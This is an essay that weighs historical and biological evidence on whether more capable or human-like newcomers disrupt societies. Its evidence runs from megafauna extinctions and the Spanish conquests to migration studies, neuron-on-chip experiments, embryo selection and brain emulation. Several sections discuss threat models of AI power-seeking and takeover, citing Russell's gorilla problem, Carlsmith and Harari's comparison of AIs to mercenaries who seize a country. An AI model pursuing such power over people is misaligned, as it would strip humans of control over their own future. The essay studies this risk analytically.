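Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that 46 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more died out over roughly the last 50,000 years. The survivors include three species of elephant, four of rhinoceros and the common hippopotamus. Svenning and colleagues count 134 known extinctions among all land mammals of 100 kg or more. Australia lost most of its large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Extinctions in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand's giant flightless birds lasted until about 600 years ago. In each region, the largest animals disappeared after people arrived or settled more densely.

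Humans had wider minds than these animals, but mainly in their goals. Elephants hear rumbles too low for human ears, and wolves follow scents that no person can detect. But humans had language and could want things no mammoth could, such as a hut built from mammoth bones. An extra sense seems fairly harmless without general intelligence. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* contrasts human intelligence, which works on nearly every kind of problem, with specialised abilities such as the echolocation of bats. Echolocation gives bats a type of information that most people can't use, but it has not disrupted human institutions.

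Researchers still dispute whether people caused the extinctions, with climate as the main rival explanation. Svenning and colleagues reject it because ice sheets had advanced and retreated many times in the previous million years without selectively killing off large animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived through severe climate changes in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they vanished from both. Many other species survived the end of the last ice age and died out in the stable climate that followed.

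Genetic evidence points the same way. The genome of a living animal preserves traces of how large its species' population used to be. Bergman and colleagues, in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used this to reconstruct the history of 139 large species that survived, and found declines in 91% of them. They estimate that the total number and weight of large animals fell by 92% to 95% in 50,000 years, and they find that the spread of humans explains the timing better than climate does. (Bergman is also an author of the Svenning review, so the two are not independent.)

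The case for climate is better in North America, which lost at least 37 genera of large animals, about 80% of the total. In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough index of population. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, their index for large animals fell when temperatures fell and showed no relationship with the index for humans. In *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022) objected that dated remains from those years are a poor guide to how many people or animals there were. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) replied that they had followed an earlier study's design and used its data. Even with perfect data, the test might miss the effect of hunting, because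 large animals breed so slowly that a small and fairly constant number of hunters could wipe them out over centuries.

Researchers' opinions depend a good deal on their discipline. Stewart, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate*, classified 360 papers published since 1959. Humans were the main cause in 23% of them, climate in another 23%, and a mixture in 20%, while most of the rest named no main cause. Humans were the more common explanation in ecology journals, and climate in journals about the ice ages. Almost all the studies of islands attributed the extinctions to people. A count of papers can't settle the matter, but the island cases and the staggered dates are hard to explain without humans. Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, modelled about 2,000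 mammal species and concluded that the last ice age weakened many populations and the spread of "culturally advanced modern humans" then wiped them out.

If people were the main cause of these extinctions, they are the best historical evidence for claim B, that a wider mind would disrupt. But range of intelligence explains only part of the pattern. Almost all the animals that died out were large, and very few species under 10 kg were lost on the continents. Small animals such as mice were no closer to human intelligence than mammoths, but they bred quickly and offered little meat.

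How suddenly animals encountered skilled human hunters may also have affected how many species died out. Africa, where humans evolved, lost far fewer species than Australia or the Americas. A common explanation is that African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt as human hunters slowly improved, while animals elsewhere met hunters who were already skilled.

Motives have also made a difference within living memory. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s and its beaver population by more than 16,000%, which they attribute to greater tolerance. People became less inclined to kill these animals over those sixty years, while the range of human intelligence did not shrink.

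### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the fate of other species to warn about machines. He wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that about ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow" (reprinted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, 2024). He calls the task of keeping humans out of the same position the *gorilla problem*. His premise, included in a longer extract in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, is that humans control other species because of their intelligence. He adds that the thought of anything more intelligent is unsettling, "whether it's a robot or an alien", so he accepts at least the weak reading of claim C, that either kind of mind could be disruptive.

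The argument holds even for a mind whose range is no wider than a human's. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines general-purpose AI as a system that can quickly learn to do well at anything humans can do well. He expects it to have far more speed, memory and input than a person. He also expects trouble to come from objectives that people specify incompletely, so his forecast depends on the machine's motives as well as its ability. Gorillas are in danger for a similar reason, since people clear their forests mostly to get farmland or timber, not to harm gorillas.

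Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), takes the comparison seriously and says it would apply in similar ways to new biological agents, human or not. But he cautions that intelligence may not be the best explanation of human control over other species, even if the term covers accumulated culture and technology. He also points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can influence how they build new agents and how much power they give them. This difference matters, provided that the builders know how to produce the motives they want and competition leaves them time to do it.

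A biologist raised another objection in a 2015 question-and-answer session with the physicist Stephen Hawking. The biologist argued that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection favoured those that reproduced most, and that nothing similar need be true of an AI. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) records that Hawking agreed a designed mind could have any goals, but replied with a version of the instrumental convergence thesis. The gorilla comparison adds no evidence for that thesis, because humans and gorillas both evolved. An artificial mind might be less expansionist than any animal, and we could not learn this from the fossil record.

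### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the closest known example of a second human-like mind. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans had spread through Eurasia. The two groups had fertile children together. People of non-African ancestry still carry about 1% to 4% Neanderthal DNA, as *Faster inference of complex demographic models from large allele frequency spectra* notes.

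Nobody knows whether modern humans were cleverer than Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the proposed explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance into four groups. Neanderthals may have been too few to sustain themselves, or a changing climate or new diseases may have killed them. Modern humans may have outcompeted them, perhaps with better hunting methods, a broader diet or superior minds. Or the larger modern human population may have absorbed them through interbreeding.

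Amadei and colleagues show that absorption alone could have been enough to make the Neanderthals disappear. They estimate that there were a few thousand Neanderthals and between ten and a hundred times as many modern humans. In their model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal bands and have children with them, and neither side has any advantage in survival or fertility. Within 10,000 to 30,000 years, almost none of the Neanderthals' distinctive genes remain.

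As a simplified example, suppose that every 200 years newcomers join a Neanderthal band and make up 5% of its parents, after which the band returns to its usual size. Each arrival multiplies the Neanderthal share of the band's ancestry by 0.95. After 90 arrivals, or 18,000 years, the share is 0.95^90, or about 1%, though no single generation would have noticed much change.

Direct evidence for this process is weaker. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* examined the genomes of ten Neanderthals who lived between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, when modern humans were already in Europe. If their recent ancestors had included modern humans, their DNA should contain several long modern human segments, because inherited segments get shorter with each generation. The longest candidate was less than half the expected length. Interbreeding therefore seems to have brought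 little modern human DNA into these bands, which is hard to reconcile with steady absorption in northwestern Europe, though absorption may have happened elsewhere. The 1% to 4% Neanderthal ancestry that survives today could have come either from a small population that merged into a much larger one or from a few mixed families in a population that then died out.

Both accounts pose a problem for claim A, that human-like newcomers would integrate. If modern humans displaced the Neanderthals, newcomers with a similar range destroyed the established population. If modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals, the newcomers integrated so thoroughly that the Neanderthals ceased to exist as a separate people. Absorption over 18,000 years would not be disruption as defined here, because any custom could adapt in that time, but the more numerous group would still have shaped nearly everything that came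 afterwards.

### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

The two sides in the Spanish conquests were undoubtedly equal in intelligence. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which was probably larger than any city in Spain. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru, and within a few years Spaniards ruled much of an empire of perhaps ten million people.

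Several advantages combined to help the Spaniards, who had steel swords, horses and some guns. In Mexico they also had tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a rival state with its own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac within months of his accession. In Peru, Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother. European diseases kept killing people long after the fighting stopped. Historians disagree about how many people lived in central Mexico before the conquest, but many estimates put the population loss over the following century at 80% to 90%.

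Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that writing also helped Pizarro, who could draw on accounts of how Cortés had taken an emperor hostage, while Atahualpa knew almost nothing about Spaniards. Either man could have understood what the other knew, so Pizarro's advantage came from what their societies had recorded and passed on.

Europeans had the same weapons and literacy in tropical Africa as in the Americas, but malaria and yellow fever killed them in large numbers, and they held little beyond coastal trading posts until the nineteenth century. This suggests that disease strongly influenced the outcome in the Americas, although African states also had iron weapons and long experience of trading with outsiders.

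The Spanish conquests are the clearest evidence that disruption does not require an intelligence wider than the human range, and they also limit claim A. The Spaniards were human, yet they brought down two empires because they arrived with military advantages and did not intend to live under local law. The two sides had equal minds but no longer had the rough equality of strength that Hume thought justice required.

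### Miami and Israel

Most people who move to another country come to work and accept its laws, and economists have measured their effect on wages and unemployment. In the spring and summer of 1980, Cuba's government let people leave from the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 crossed to Florida. Around half settled in Miami. In *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1990), the economist David Card estimated that they increased the city's labour force by 7%. He compared wages and unemployment in Miami over the next few years with those in Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa–St Petersburg, and found almost no effect on less-skilled workers, even Cubans who had arrived earlier.

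Card suggested that Miami was unusually well prepared because it had absorbed Cubans for two decades and had many industries that employed unskilled workers. He also thought that some people who would otherwise have moved to Miami went elsewhere. If so, part of the adjustment happened outside the city, and his comparison would not have measured it.

George Borjas reopened the question in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017). About 60% of the refugees had not finished high school, so he looked only at non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 without a high-school diploma, who would have competed with them directly. These men's wages in Miami fell 10% to 30% relative to those of similar men in other cities.

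Critics replied that this group was too narrow. The survey Borjas relied on included only about twenty such men in Miami each year, so a few unusual answers could move the average. Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov used larger samples that included women and a wider range of ages, and found no significant fall in wages. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt pointed out that the survey began including more low-income Black men in Miami around the time of the boatlift. Their lower pay would have reduced the measured average even if nobody's wages had changed. Borjas answered that the fall remained after he adjusted for race. An effect on Miami's workers as a whole looks unlikely, but the data are too limited to rule out a wage loss among the men most like the newcomers.

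Israel received a proportionally larger inflow, which increased its population by 12% between 1990 and 1994, after the Soviet Union relaxed its limits on emigration. In *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market* (2001), Rachel Friedberg compared Israelis in occupations that many immigrants entered with those in occupations that few entered. Wages grew more slowly where there were more immigrants. But those occupations may already have been doing badly, leaving immigrants with openings that nobody else wanted. To separate the two explanations, Friedberg used immigrants' former occupations in the Soviet Union, which predict where they would look for work but don't reflect conditions in Israel. With this correction, she found no harm to Israeli workers' wages.

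| Study | Size of inflow | Comparison group | Effect on existing workers' wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, Miami | 7% of the labour force | Workers in four other cities | Almost none |
| Borjas, Miami | About 20% more workers without a high-school diploma | Similar men in other cities | A fall of 10% to 30% for non-Hispanic men without a diploma |
| Friedberg, Israel | 12% of the population in about four years | Israelis in occupations that fewer immigrants entered | No harm after correcting for immigrants' choice of occupation |

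Israel's politics absorbed the newcomers too. They became citizens on arrival, and in 1996 a new party representing them won seven of the 120 seats in parliament and joined the governing coalition.

These cases support claim A for newcomers who arrive in limited numbers and accept the existing order. They are much weaker evidence about an inflow that keeps growing. Seven per cent of the American labour force is about 12 million people, and a million emulated workers who doubled in number every six months would pass that figure within two years. They would then keep doubling, whereas the boats from Mariel stopped after a few months.

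### Harari's AI immigrants

The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AIs to immigrants in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he predicted an immigration crisis in every country, in which the immigrants will be "millions of AIs" that travel at the speed of light and need no visas. He said they would bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers. He also said people commonly fear that human immigrants take jobs, change the local culture and are politically disloyal. He doubted that these fears were true of all human immigrants but was certain that they would be true of AIs. He thought the AIs would probably be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States.

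The comparison is most useful for asking who should decide on admission. Countries have rules about which people may enter, work, own property and vote, but software from abroad can take over many of the same jobs without any debate about whether to admit it. Harari is also right that a newcomer's loyalties matter as much as its abilities.

The comparison between AI and immigrants is weaker in economic terms. Immigrants spend much of their wages nearby, which creates work for other people and is one reason why wages in Miami may have held up, whereas the income from an AI worker goes to its owner, who may live on another continent. An immigrant also has one body and may raise children who feel at home in the new country, while a company can copy an AI as often as it can afford to and use an update to change whose interests it serves. Harari slightly overstates his point about visas, since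 governments can block a foreign service or fine its provider.

In the same speech, Harari said that AIs have no body or mind and that there is no evidence they can feel anything. He warned of a future financial system too complicated for any human to follow. He compared people in that position to horses, which can see someone trade them for gold coins but cannot understand money. This is an argument for claim B and has little to do with immigration.

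Harari also told a story that is closer to the conquests than to Miami. Vortigern, a king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it over. Harari called the story part myth and part history. The story depends on the newcomers having their own weapons and purposes, and its plot would be the same whichever side had the wider intelligence.

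The moderator, neuroscientist Irene Tracey, was less pessimistic about human work. People still enjoy watching the Olympics even though many animals and machines can outperform the athletes, and she expected to keep preferring Harari's books to an AI's. Harari asked whether she would also choose a human financial adviser over an AI that gave better advice. Both may be right about different jobs. Hanson's growth model showed how much such preferences could affect wages.

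### Culture as the source of human power

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their dominance to *cumulative culture*, in which each generation learns skills from the last and improves them, until the group has techniques that no single member could have invented. On his account, the spread of *Homo sapiens* and the gorilla problem don't show what a more intelligent individual can do to a less intelligent one, though they seem to.

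One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia from south to north and were starving near Cooper Creek in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there, partly on a fern called nardoo. Their way of preparing it removed a substance that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers ate plenty of nardoo but did not follow the whole procedure, and Burke and Wills died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked knowledge that had taken many generations to accumulate.

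Henrich also cites an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same set of tests to two-year-old children and to both young and adult apes. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause. The children were far better at learning by watching someone else.

If Henrich is right, the size of a population and the contact between its members affect what it can do. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Inuit in the far northwest of Greenland. Although their brains had not changed, the survivors lost the ability to make kayaks and bows, and did not recover it until other Inuit arrived some forty years later. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues more generally that many animals achieve more together than alone, but that humans have gone further beyond what an individual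 can do than any other species.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define general intelligence. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* describes a standard view that includes cumulative cultural learning in the definition, and cites Henrich in support. Explaining human power by individual intelligence or by culture still leads to different predictions about a single new mind. If individual intelligence gave humans their power, one mind wider than the human range could be dangerous alone. If culture did, a lone genius would be no more of a threat than one modern human without tools among the mammoths, and the danger would come from a group whose members could share and build on what they learned.

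This is not very reassuring about machines. Carlsmith notes that non-human agents can also form groups and create technology. Russell expects every general-purpose AI to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race. Such a system would not have to wait forty years for its neighbours to reteach it a lost technique. Digital minds that pool their experience, as Genewein and colleagues describe, could accumulate culture faster than people do, even if each had an ordinary human range.

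The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, says that human culture already is the superintelligence that Good and Bostrom wrote about. She dates the intelligence explosion to about 10,000 years ago, give or take 2,000 years. Before then, macaques outnumbered members of the human family, and afterwards the human population grew rapidly. Of the many proposed causes, her favourite is writing, which gave people a memory outside their heads, so they could experiment instead of repeating the same rituals to preserve what they knew. She describes the elimination of land mammals as an unintended consequence of people pursuing their own happiness.

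Her date doesn't fit her cause well. The earliest known writing is only a little over 5,000 years old. Farming began at about the time she gives and could explain the growth in numbers by itself. Most of the large-animal extinctions were over before writing existed. The Incas governed their empire with records made of knotted cords, which most scholars do not consider full writing. Writing probably sped up a process that language and teaching had started much earlier.

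Bryson's larger claim holds despite these problems, though it depends on a looser definition of superintelligence than Bostrom's. If a culture counts as a superintelligence, humans have lived inside one for thousands of years. Its members' intelligence falls within the ordinary human range, but together they sequence genomes and map the seabed by sonar. The result was catastrophic for other large animals, while for most people it has been a long improvement, interrupted by disasters such as the one in Mexico. That contrast again suggests that the most important factor is whom the more powerful system serves.

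### Confounding and missing cases

History and evolution offer very few cases, and in each one several things changed at once. Nobody can rerun the conquest of Mexico without smallpox, or the meeting with the Neanderthals with equal numbers on both sides. The extinction record is also hard to interpret, because Svenning and colleagues describe emerging evidence that earlier human species had begun to reduce the number of large animals long before modern humans spread. Those species presumably had a narrower range of mental abilities than ours, so the damage may have grown gradually with hunting skill instead of starting when intelligence crossed some threshold.

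The most direct test of claim B is also missing. It would need newcomers with a wider range than humans, no advantage in numbers or weapons, and no quarrel with the people already there. In past meetings of this kind, humans have always been the ones with the wider range, and the animals they met had no courts, markets or laws that could have adapted.

Finally, none of the newcomers was mechanical, which could bias the historical record in either direction. The record may understate how quickly a mechanical mind could change a society, because every conquistador and Mariel refugee grew up slowly and had only one body. It may also overstate the danger, because all the newcomers had evolved appetites for food, territory and offspring that a designed mind might lack.

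## Laboratory work on living neurons, enhanced humans and brain emulation

Immigrants already exist, and several companies are trying to build a machine superintelligence. The table's other two cases, a biological mind wider than ours and a human-like mind running on a computer, don't exist yet, but laboratories may eventually produce them. The closest work comes from biologists who grow neurons on electronic chips, clinics that help parents choose among embryos, and a small group of neuroscientists who want to copy brains into software.

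### DishBrain

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes training neurons in a dish to play a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. The researchers spread 800,000 to a million cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip with electrodes that could stimulate the cells and record their activity. They called the system DishBrain.

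Eight of the electrodes signalled the ball's position. The choice of electrode showed how high the ball was, and the rate of the pulses, between 4 and 40 a second, showed how far away it was. The cells' own activity controlled the paddle, which moved up when one set of regions on the chip was more active than another and down when the balance reversed.

The team could not reward a dish of cells with food, so they relied on the free energy principle. This theory, developed by the neuroscientist and co-author Karl Friston, holds that living systems act to make their sensations more predictable. The cells received a short, regular burst of pulses on all eight electrodes after each hit, and four seconds of random pulses after each miss. If the theory was right, the cells' activity would shift towards patterns that kept the ball in play.

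The team ran 399 test sessions and compared the first five minutes of each with the next fifteen. Rallies grew longer for both mouse and human neurons. They did not grow longer on chips without cells, in cultures that received no signals about the ball, or in a simulation that moved the paddle at random. The human neurons started out worse than the empty chips and finished slightly ahead of the mouse neurons. When measured by the number of rallies with more than three hits, the human cultures clearly beat only the random simulation.

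A second experiment, of 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures received the random pulses, some received silence before the game restarted, and for the rest the ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures that received random pulses improved during a session, so information about the ball was not enough without feedback. Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning from one session to the next, and the cultures seemed to learn the game afresh each time.

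The paper's title started an argument. Thirty neuroscientists signed a critical letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, denied overselling the work. They said they had used "sentience" in a narrow technical sense, which their original paper defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They admitted leaving out some relevant earlier studies. Kagan had already told Scientific American that the neurons were far from a brain and showed no signs of consciousness. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

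Improvement at Pong is weak evidence of intelligence in any material, because a gel can improve at it too. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a water-filled polymer to a similar game. An electric field pulls ions to one part of the gel quickly, but they drift back much more slowly, so their distribution keeps a trace of earlier stimulation. The researchers used the ion concentrations to steer the paddle, and the gel's performance improved over time.

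DishBrain is more informative about range. Mice and people don't normally sense an object's position as a pulse rate on one of eight electrodes, but the cells' activity still adapted to this signal. Living neurons can apparently make some use of a new type of information if an engineer converts it into electrical pulses. However, the cultures had almost no range of goals, because the experimenters decided what counted as success and the cells had no way to pursue anything else.

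### Biological computers and organoids

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, now sells a computer called the CL1 that contains living human neurons. Jacobs reports in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* that the company began shipping the first 115 units in 2025. A sealed chamber filters the cells' waste and controls their temperature and gases. The cells live for up to six months under ideal conditions.

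In 2026 the company showed about 200,000 neurons playing the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play 'Doom'* reports that Sean Cole, an independent developer with little experience of biological computing, set this up in about a week. The neurons did better than random firing but often lost. Software translated the game into pulses and the cells' activity into moves, so without controls like DishBrain's it is hard to tell how much of the skill came from the cells. Geo News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play 'Doom'* (2026) adds that the cells cannot yet produce consistent, programmable results.

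The company's strongest claim is that neurons learn from less practice than software does. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, tested this by comparing DishBrain with three standard learning programs. A culture got through about 69 rallies in a twenty-minute session, so the researchers trained each program on 70. With so little practice, the cultures did better. Several of the researchers work for Cortical Labs, and the 70-rally limit favours the neurons, because a computer can simulate that many in seconds and keep training. Still, the result counts in biology's favour for tasks where practice is scarce and can't be simulated.

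The claim that neurons save energy is harder to support with present equipment. A human brain runs about 86 billion neurons on roughly 20 watts. Jacobs reports that a rack of 30 CL1 units draws 850 to 1,000 watts. At 200,000 neurons per unit, the rack holds 6 million neurons, so it uses more than half a million times as much power per neuron as a brain, presumably because most of the power goes to electronics and life support. One CL1 also has only about one neuron for every 430,000 in a human brain. More neurons alone would not produce a wider mind, though, since an elephant has about three times as many as a person.

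Other laboratories use *brain organoids*, small balls of neural tissue grown from stem cells, with a more brain-like structure than a flat layer of neurons. In *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence*, Hongwei Cai and colleagues (2023) converted recordings of eight people speaking Japanese vowels into electrical pulses and sent them through an organoid. A conventional program then learned to identify the speaker from the organoid's response, and was right about 78% of the time. In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids*, Robbins and colleagues (2026) connected mouse organoids to a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. A learning program chose which neurons to stimulate as training, and most organoids kept the pole up better with this training than with random stimulation or none.

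Both experiments relied on ordinary software for an essential part of the work. Organoids also have no proper blood supply, so oxygen cannot reach the middle of a large one, and most stay a few millimetres across. No one has grown anything close to a general intelligence in a dish, so a biological mind wider than ours would more plausibly begin with a whole human brain.

### Choosing among embryos

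Companies already sell one form of enhancement, embryo selection. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people who have taken cognitive tests or reported how long they stayed in education. For each of many common DNA variants, they estimate whether it is associated with slightly higher test scores or slightly more time in education. A *polygenic score* adds up these estimates for one person. A couple has IVF, and the clinic takes a few cells from each embryo. A laboratory reads the DNA and calculates each embryo's score, and the clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score to the womb.

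A short formula gives the average gain in IQ over an embryo picked at random:

gain = k × 15 × √(r² / 2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The term r² is the share of that variation in the population that the polygenic score predicts. It is halved because embryos with the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. The term k is how many standard deviations above the average embryo the best one is likely to be, and is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

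| Share of IQ variation the score predicts | Gain from the best of 5 embryos | Gain from the best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |

Published estimates differ mainly because they assume different values of r². Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, which matches the top row and assumes a score far better than any that existed. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which extends their work, puts the upper limit on the gain at about 9 points for scores based on common DNA variants. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, found an average gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the day. They also found that, in real families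 with many children, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

Choosing from more embryos helps surprisingly little. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of a hundred would add 18.8 IQ points, and the best of a thousand 24.3. But they thought picking the best of ten in each of five successive generations might add up to 65 points.

Companies have been more optimistic than Karavani and colleagues. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics, an American start-up, was telling couples that embryo selection could add more than six points to a child's IQ. By the formula, a six-point gain requires a score that predicts about 14% of the variation in IQ if a couple has ten embryos to choose from. With a hundred embryos, the score would need to predict only about 5%, but few couples produce close to that many. In 2025 two more American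 companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, advertised predictions of IQ.

Independent tests have concentrated on disease. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, from 2026, compared choosing embryos by their genetic score for breast cancer with choosing them by the usual quality grade. The two choices typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether this would affect a child's health. The study also notes that polygenic scores work less well among relatives than in the general population, which would make the gains in the table too high. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, says most of the data on the technique come from models rather than patient outcomes. Professional societies warn that the technique is not ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical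 care*.

### Higher scores and new senses

Even a gain of ten IQ points would leave a child well inside the human range. Embryo selection only picks among children a couple might have had anyway. The chosen child might learn calculus sooner, but she would see, hear and want the same kinds of things as everyone else.

Many generations of selection could produce people unlike any who have lived, but breeders who select for a trait usually get more of that trait. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised three strains of chicken side by side, and at eight weeks the 2005 strain weighed more than four times as much as the 1957 strain. Sixty-five extra IQ points might likewise give someone extraordinary skill at what IQ tests measure. It is unclear whether so much extra skill would eventually amount to a new kind of understanding, which is the question Vinge raised with his fast-thinking dog.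 Embryo selection is too slow to settle it soon.

Experiments on animals have widened perception more directly. In *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, Eric Thomson, Rafael Carra and Miguel Nicolelis (2013) fixed infrared detectors to the heads of adult rats and wired them to the part of the brain that handles touch. At first the rats scratched their faces when the detector was active, but within about a month they could follow the invisible light to its source. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Katherine Mancuso and colleagues (2009) gave adult squirrel monkeys the gene for a light-sensitive pigment they had lacked from birth, and the monkeys began to tell red from green.

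Given these results, a person who can sense a new type of information seems much closer than a person with a superhuman intellect. The results also show that a mind can meet one part of the definition of a wider-than-human mind without the other. The rats gained a new sense but used it to find water, which they had wanted before the operation. Similarly, a person who could see infrared might be a better firefighter with the same kinds of goals as her colleagues, and existing institutions could probably cope with her.

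### Copying a brain

Filling the other empty cell would require a brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves that term for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, and calls a model that reproduces only the behaviour a *simulation*. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent something. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

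The distinction matters for claim A, that a human-like mind on a new substrate would integrate. An imitation of a law-abiding clerk might write exactly like her but behave quite differently from her in a situation she never described.

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring and recordings of its activity. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress on both for five species.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped by late 2025 | Most activity recorded at once |
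|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, in about ten datasets | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for adults | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, with corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of the neurons |
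| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small areas, in hospital patients |

The largest brain with a complete wiring map is therefore the adult fruit fly's. Researchers have identified about 16,000 cells in the human sample but have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons.

Simulations have advanced furthest in the same small animals. Models of the worm control a simulated body and reproduce some of its basic behaviours. A model of the whole fly brain has correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Engineers have also run simulations of roughly human size on large clusters of graphics chips, to test whether computers could handle that scale. These simulations use simplified neurons and do not copy any person's brain wiring. Memory is now a bigger obstacle than calculation. A single advanced chip can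 calculate fast enough to simulate a mouse brain, but it holds only 288 gigabytes of the one to two terabytes of memory needed.

The cost of mapping neurons has fallen a long way, but it would have to fall much further to make mapping a human brain practical. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish larva's. Mapping a person's brain for a billion dollars would require a cost of about a cent per neuron. The images alone would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

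A complete map would still not be enough, because nobody can reliably work out what a neuron does from its connections. Most maps lack information about the molecules that determine how strongly one cell affects another. Recordings of neural activity could fill some of the gaps, but researchers rarely have both from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep anyone from recording every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. They hope to learn the rules that connect structure to function in worms, flies and fish, and then apply them to larger brains, though it is unclear whether the rules will carry over.

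Current models also leave out most *neuromodulators*, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave and strongly affect mood, appetite and motivation. An early human emulation might therefore reproduce a person's memories better than her motives, and the argument that an emulated clerk would be safe to live with depends on her motives.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. More money could speed up the research, and automated tracing has already removed much of the manual work. For now, though, the best candidates for a human-like mind on a machine are AI systems trained on human writing, and by this standard they are simulations at most.

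### Timescales and the two readings of "regardless"

An embryo selected in 2026 will not become an adult until the mid-2040s. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years, with large effects possible over several generations. At 25 years each, five generations take 125 years. Because well under 1% of the world's children are born through IVF, the first selected children would be a small minority. They would start school fifteen years before they started work, so governments would have plenty of warning.

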